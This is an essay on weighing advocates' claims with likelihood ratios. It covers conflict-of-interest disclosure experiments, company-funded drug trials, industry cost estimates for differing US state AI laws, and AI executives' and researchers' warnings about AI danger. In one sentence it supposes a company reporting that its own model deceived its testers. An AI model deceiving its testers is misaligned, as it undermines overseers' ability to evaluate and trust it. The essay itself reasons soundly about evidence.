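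Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a bill would cost a typical hospital more than $1 million a year. A trade group that opposes the bill says it would. The group would be 95 percent likely to make this claim if it were true and 80 percent likely if it were false, because the claim helps its campaign either way.

Among 1,000 bills like this one, the cost would exceed $1 million for 300. The trade group would claim that it does for 285 of those 300 and for 560 of the other 700. The claim would therefore be true for 285 of 845 bills, or 34 percent. Hearing it raises the observer's estimate of the chance that the cost exceeds $1 million from 30 to 34 percent.

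A safety group that supports the bill might make the same claim about hospitals. That would be a statement against interest, because it would hurt the group's case if people believed it. The group might well keep quiet even if the claim were true, so the probability of hearing it in that case is only 0.40. The group would hardly ever make the claim if it were false, so the probability in that case is 0.05. Out of 1,000 bills, the group would make the claim truthfully about 120 times and wrongly about 35 times, so an observer who hears it should be 77 percent sure it is true.

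The odds after hearing a statement equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A 30 percent chance is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 8 gives odds of 3.4, or a 77 percent chance.

| What the observer hears | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade group says the bill is expensive | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 34% |
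| Trade group doesn't mention hospital costs | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Safety group says the bill is expensive | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 77% |
| Someone who calls every bill expensive says so again | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |

An advocate's omissions can be more informative than their claims. If the trade group publishes a long list of objections that leaves out hospital costs, the observer should think those costs much less likely.

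The probabilities in the table are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely. But an observer can usually tell a ratio near 1 from a ratio near 8 by asking whether the speaker would have said the same thing even if it were false. An observer can also check the speaker's past claims. If a group predicted disaster before each of the last ten laws and all ten turned out to be cheap, its next prediction is very weak evidence.

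### Opponents who cancel and allies who don't add up

At most, an observer should normally ignore a claim completely, as in the last row of the table, and keep believing what they believed before. Someone who concludes that a rule must be good because a venture capitalist opposes it goes further than ignoring the claim. That would make sense only if venture capitalists opposed good rules more often than bad ones.

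Two opposed advocates cancel out only if their likelihood ratios multiply to exactly 1, regardless of their budgets. Suppose the safety group denies that the bill is expensive, and would do so with probability 0.80 if it were expensive and 0.95 if it were not. These probabilities mirror the trade group's, so an observer who hears both is back at 30 percent. But if the safety group is more honest, and would deny a real cost only half the time, its denial is stronger evidence than the trade group's claim, and the observer's estimate should fall to 21 percent.

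Even when two advocates' claims cancel out, the observer is left with their original estimate, which need not be halfway between the two claims. An observer who started at 30 percent should not move to 50 percent just because one side says yes and the other says no.

Several weak sources can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. If ten groups like the trade group each studied hospital costs separately and made the same claim, the observer should multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times, which gives a probability of about 70 percent. If all ten are repeating one study, they count as one source, and the observer should stay at 34 percent.

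Ten groups with the same funder usually amount to more than one independent source but fewer than ten, because they may do their own research but are not fully independent. This applies both to nonprofits that depend on Coefficient Giving and to trade associations that depend on Google and Meta.

### How well do people discount in practice?

Experiments suggest that people are bad at discounting advice for conflicts of interest, and that telling them about a conflict can leave them worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) is the best-known demonstration, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

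In the experiment, 147 students tried to value jars of coins. Some played estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. The rest played advisors, who could examine the jar closely and then wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Some advisors earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed too high. Only some of the estimators paired with the second group knew about that incentive. The jars held $18.16 on average.

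| | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high guesses, estimator not told | Advisor paid for high guesses, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisors whose incentives were disclosed raised their suggestions by another $4, while estimators increased their discount by only about $2.50. The typical error grew because individual estimates varied widely, even though their average, shown in the last column, was nearly correct.

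Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why the advisors exaggerated more. The advisors expected estimators to discount their advice, so they inflated it to compensate. And once the estimators had been warned, misleading them may have felt fair.

Nearly everyone in the experiment undervalued the coin jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and discounting it could make an estimate worse. A second experiment with 261 people avoided this problem by using local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors paid for high guesses again exaggerated more when they disclosed their incentives. They suggested about $236,000 when their incentives were secret and $255,000 when they had to write them down for the estimator.

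Even an explicit warning may not help. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

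Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those studies often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers are often biased without knowing it, which is harder for a listener to allow for. Lobbyists on both sides of the AI fight resemble the advisers in the last column of the table, because members of Congress know whom they work for. They may expect listeners to discount their claims and exaggerate to compensate.

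### Doctors reading company-funded trials

*A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether experts discount industry-funded research sensibly. The researchers gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials of high, medium or low quality. Each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the government's National Institutes of Health, or did not mention funding. The physicians recognised the better trials, but they trusted company-funded ones less whatever their quality. Aaron Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the discount was similar for good and bad studies.

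This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than who paid for it. But The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that some faults don't show in a published paper, such as missing data or unfavourable trials that the company never published. If those faults are more common in company research, it is rational to discount even company trials that look large and well designed. The Cochrane review supports this, since company-funded studies had better blinding than others and still favoured the product more often.

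The Cochrane figures also give a rough idea of how large the discount should be. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials favour 80 percent of the drugs that work and 20 percent of those that don't. Suppose also that company funding turns 27 percent of unfavourable results into favourable ones, which would make company trials 1.27 times as likely to favour the drug, the same ratio as in the review. Company trials would then favour 85 percent of the drugs that work and 42 percent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio of a favourable result would fall from 4 to about 2. After one such result, a reader should be 80 percent sure that the drug works if the trial was independent, and 67 percent sure if the company paid for it. A reader who ignored company trials would therefore lose useful evidence, even if the whole gap in the Cochrane review is due to bias.

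Not all doctors apply a discount. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of a new antipsychotic. Those who read that a drug company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.6 out of 10, and the others rated it 4.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The psychiatrists still strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* likewise found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners.

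The psychiatrists also failed to give extra weight to statements against interest. When a drug company pays for a trial and reports that a new drug is no better than an existing one, readers should find that result especially believable. The psychiatrists gave more credit to such negative results than to positive ones, but the size of the difference didn't depend on who had paid for the trial.

### What does a patchwork of state laws cost?

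Most of the large estimates of what differing state AI laws cost come from groups that want Congress to override those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to CFO Dive, the association lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

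CCIA would probably have published a large number whether or not the true one was large, so the headline figure is very weak evidence unless the calculation behind it holds up. About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. In another CCIA article, its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put the savings at up to $269 billion over a decade, including up to $204 billion in tax revenue. One economist's estimates differ by more than a factor of two, so they give little idea of the real figure.

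Another widely used estimate comes from Crenshaw and Richards (2025), who warn in a piece for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that applying Colorado's original AI Act nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs. They scaled up an estimate of roughly 40,000 lost jobs in Colorado by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank.

The institute based this figure on an assumption, not a finding, that the law would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries, and used an economic model to estimate the effects. Its estimates for AI developers and the wider technology sector, based on other assumptions, ranged from 328 jobs to 30,359. Crenshaw and Richards write that the institute "projects" the 1 percent, which they call a fall in productivity, so a reader of their article would not know it was an assumption. Nobody can now check that assumption against what happened, because Colorado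 replaced the act weeks before it was due to take effect, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains.

Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article, seems to give harder evidence. It describes PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI rules, faced costs of more than $344,000 per project and later went out of business. It also cites Harvard researchers who found that a jump in compliance costs could turn a start-up's 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss.

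Both figures come from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) by Wu and Liu, who were PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive, so the company's experience and the Harvard research are one source. The profit margins come from a simulation of an imaginary company. The three projects described were in China, an unnamed European city and Japan. The European one had the $10,000 budget and ended up costing $200,000. These detailed cases are not evidence about American state laws. Wu and Liu did argue that inconsistent rules hurt small companies, but their remedy included a new regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.

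The Fortune article also says compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems, a figure from a study of the EU's AI Act led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the researchers objected to this sort of use. They had estimated 17 percent only for high-risk systems, which they assumed were a tenth of all AI systems, and only for companies that didn't already meet any of the requirements. CEPS did the study for the European Commission, which wanted the law, so it may have had some reason to keep its estimates low. Wu and Liu think it did underestimate the costs. But anyone can read the study and confirm what the 17 percent refers to.

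The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies and wants preemption, uses the same figure more carefully, limiting it to systems "subject to regulation". It also concedes that the full financial impact of differing state laws "remains unclear". Because a group campaigning against those laws had good reason to omit this, the concession deserves more weight than any of the estimates.

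It is easier to count state AI laws than to estimate what they cost. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*, which is more favorable to the state laws, found that only 26 of the laws enacted that year directly regulated AI companies. *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* found that roughly 40 percent of the bills did not really seem to be about AI. These counts suggest a much smaller patchwork than the headline figure does. But one demanding law in California could cost more than a hundred trivial ones elsewhere, and a count of laws on AI companies omits duties that ordinary businesses may face when they use AI.

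An observer who rejects the estimates of $600 billion and 713,000 jobs should return to whatever they thought before hearing them, not conclude that the patchwork costs nothing. Following several different sets of rules plainly costs companies something, but the published estimates give little idea how much.

### Can a warning be an advertisement?

Dario Amodei's estimate that AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of destroying humanity looks like a statement against interest, since few executives say such things about their own products. If the warning could only harm Anthropic, its likelihood ratio might be as high as the 8 in the hospital example.

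But a warning can also serve as advertising. A model that frightens governments sounds worth paying for, and a company that talks about danger may seem more trustworthy than one that doesn't. Suppose these benefits raise the probability that a company would issue a false warning from 0.05 to 0.20, while the probability of a true one stays at 0.40. The ratio of the true-warning probability to the false-warning probability then falls from 8 to 2, and a listener who started at 30 percent should move to 46 percent instead of 77 percent.

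Advertising is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Amodei was writing about AI accidents years before Anthropic existed. But his sincerity doesn't show that his estimate is right.

Some warnings cost a company more than others. Saying that AI in general is dangerous hurts competitors as much as the speaker. A report that the company's own model deceived its testers deserves more belief, because it could send customers elsewhere. Delaying a profitable model costs the company even more than publishing such a report.

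An observer can also compare a company's warnings with the rules it asks for. Anthropic's draft bill was much milder than its public warnings would suggest, which is a reason to discount those warnings. Amodei later promised to support stricter rules, but making that promise required little sacrifice.

The same test applies to reassurance. An investor in AI companies would probably say that AI will do enormous good whether or not that was true, so Marc Andreessen's confidence is weak evidence that it will. His arguments may still be good, and readers can judge them for themselves.

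### Should a resignation change anyone's mind?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but they left after years of work, presumably with shares that had already vested.

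Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and could gain if the warning made AI look powerful or lose if it led to strict rules. His post also received more than 115 million views, and fame can help someone who wants to work in AI safety. Still, few people would give up shares in one of the world's most valuable companies for publicity.

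A costly resignation is very good evidence that a person is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI is as dangerous as a researcher says. The researcher would have a 60 percent chance of believing this if it were true and a 30 percent chance if it were false, since AI safety attracts people who worry. Suppose also that a researcher who believes it has a 10 percent chance of resigning in protest, and one who doesn't has a 0.1 percent chance. A resignation would then raise the probability that the researcher is sincere from 39 percent to 98 percent, but the probability that the danger is real only from 30 percent to 46 percent.

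The public also hears about the researchers who resign and rarely about those who stay because they aren't worried. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 researchers has a 0.5 percent chance of resigning in protest if the danger is real and a 0.1 percent chance if it is not. The chance that at least one resigns is then 99 percent if the danger is real and 63 percent if it is not, so the news that someone has resigned has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. Five resignations would be much stronger evidence than one, because an average of five researchers would resign if the danger were real and only one if it were not.

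Coxon's main claim was about what his colleagues believe, and an insider is a good witness to that. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet. The two are not independent witnesses to the danger itself, because they worked at the same company and probably heard many of the same arguments. But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is much harder to explain as advertising, because it makes the company look unprepared without making its product look powerful.

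Coxon also admitted to Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he worried about what pressure to race would do in future. He had just resigned in protest, and his story would have been stronger if he had accused the company of compromising safety already. Observers should therefore find it fairly believable that he didn't see this happen in his four months there.
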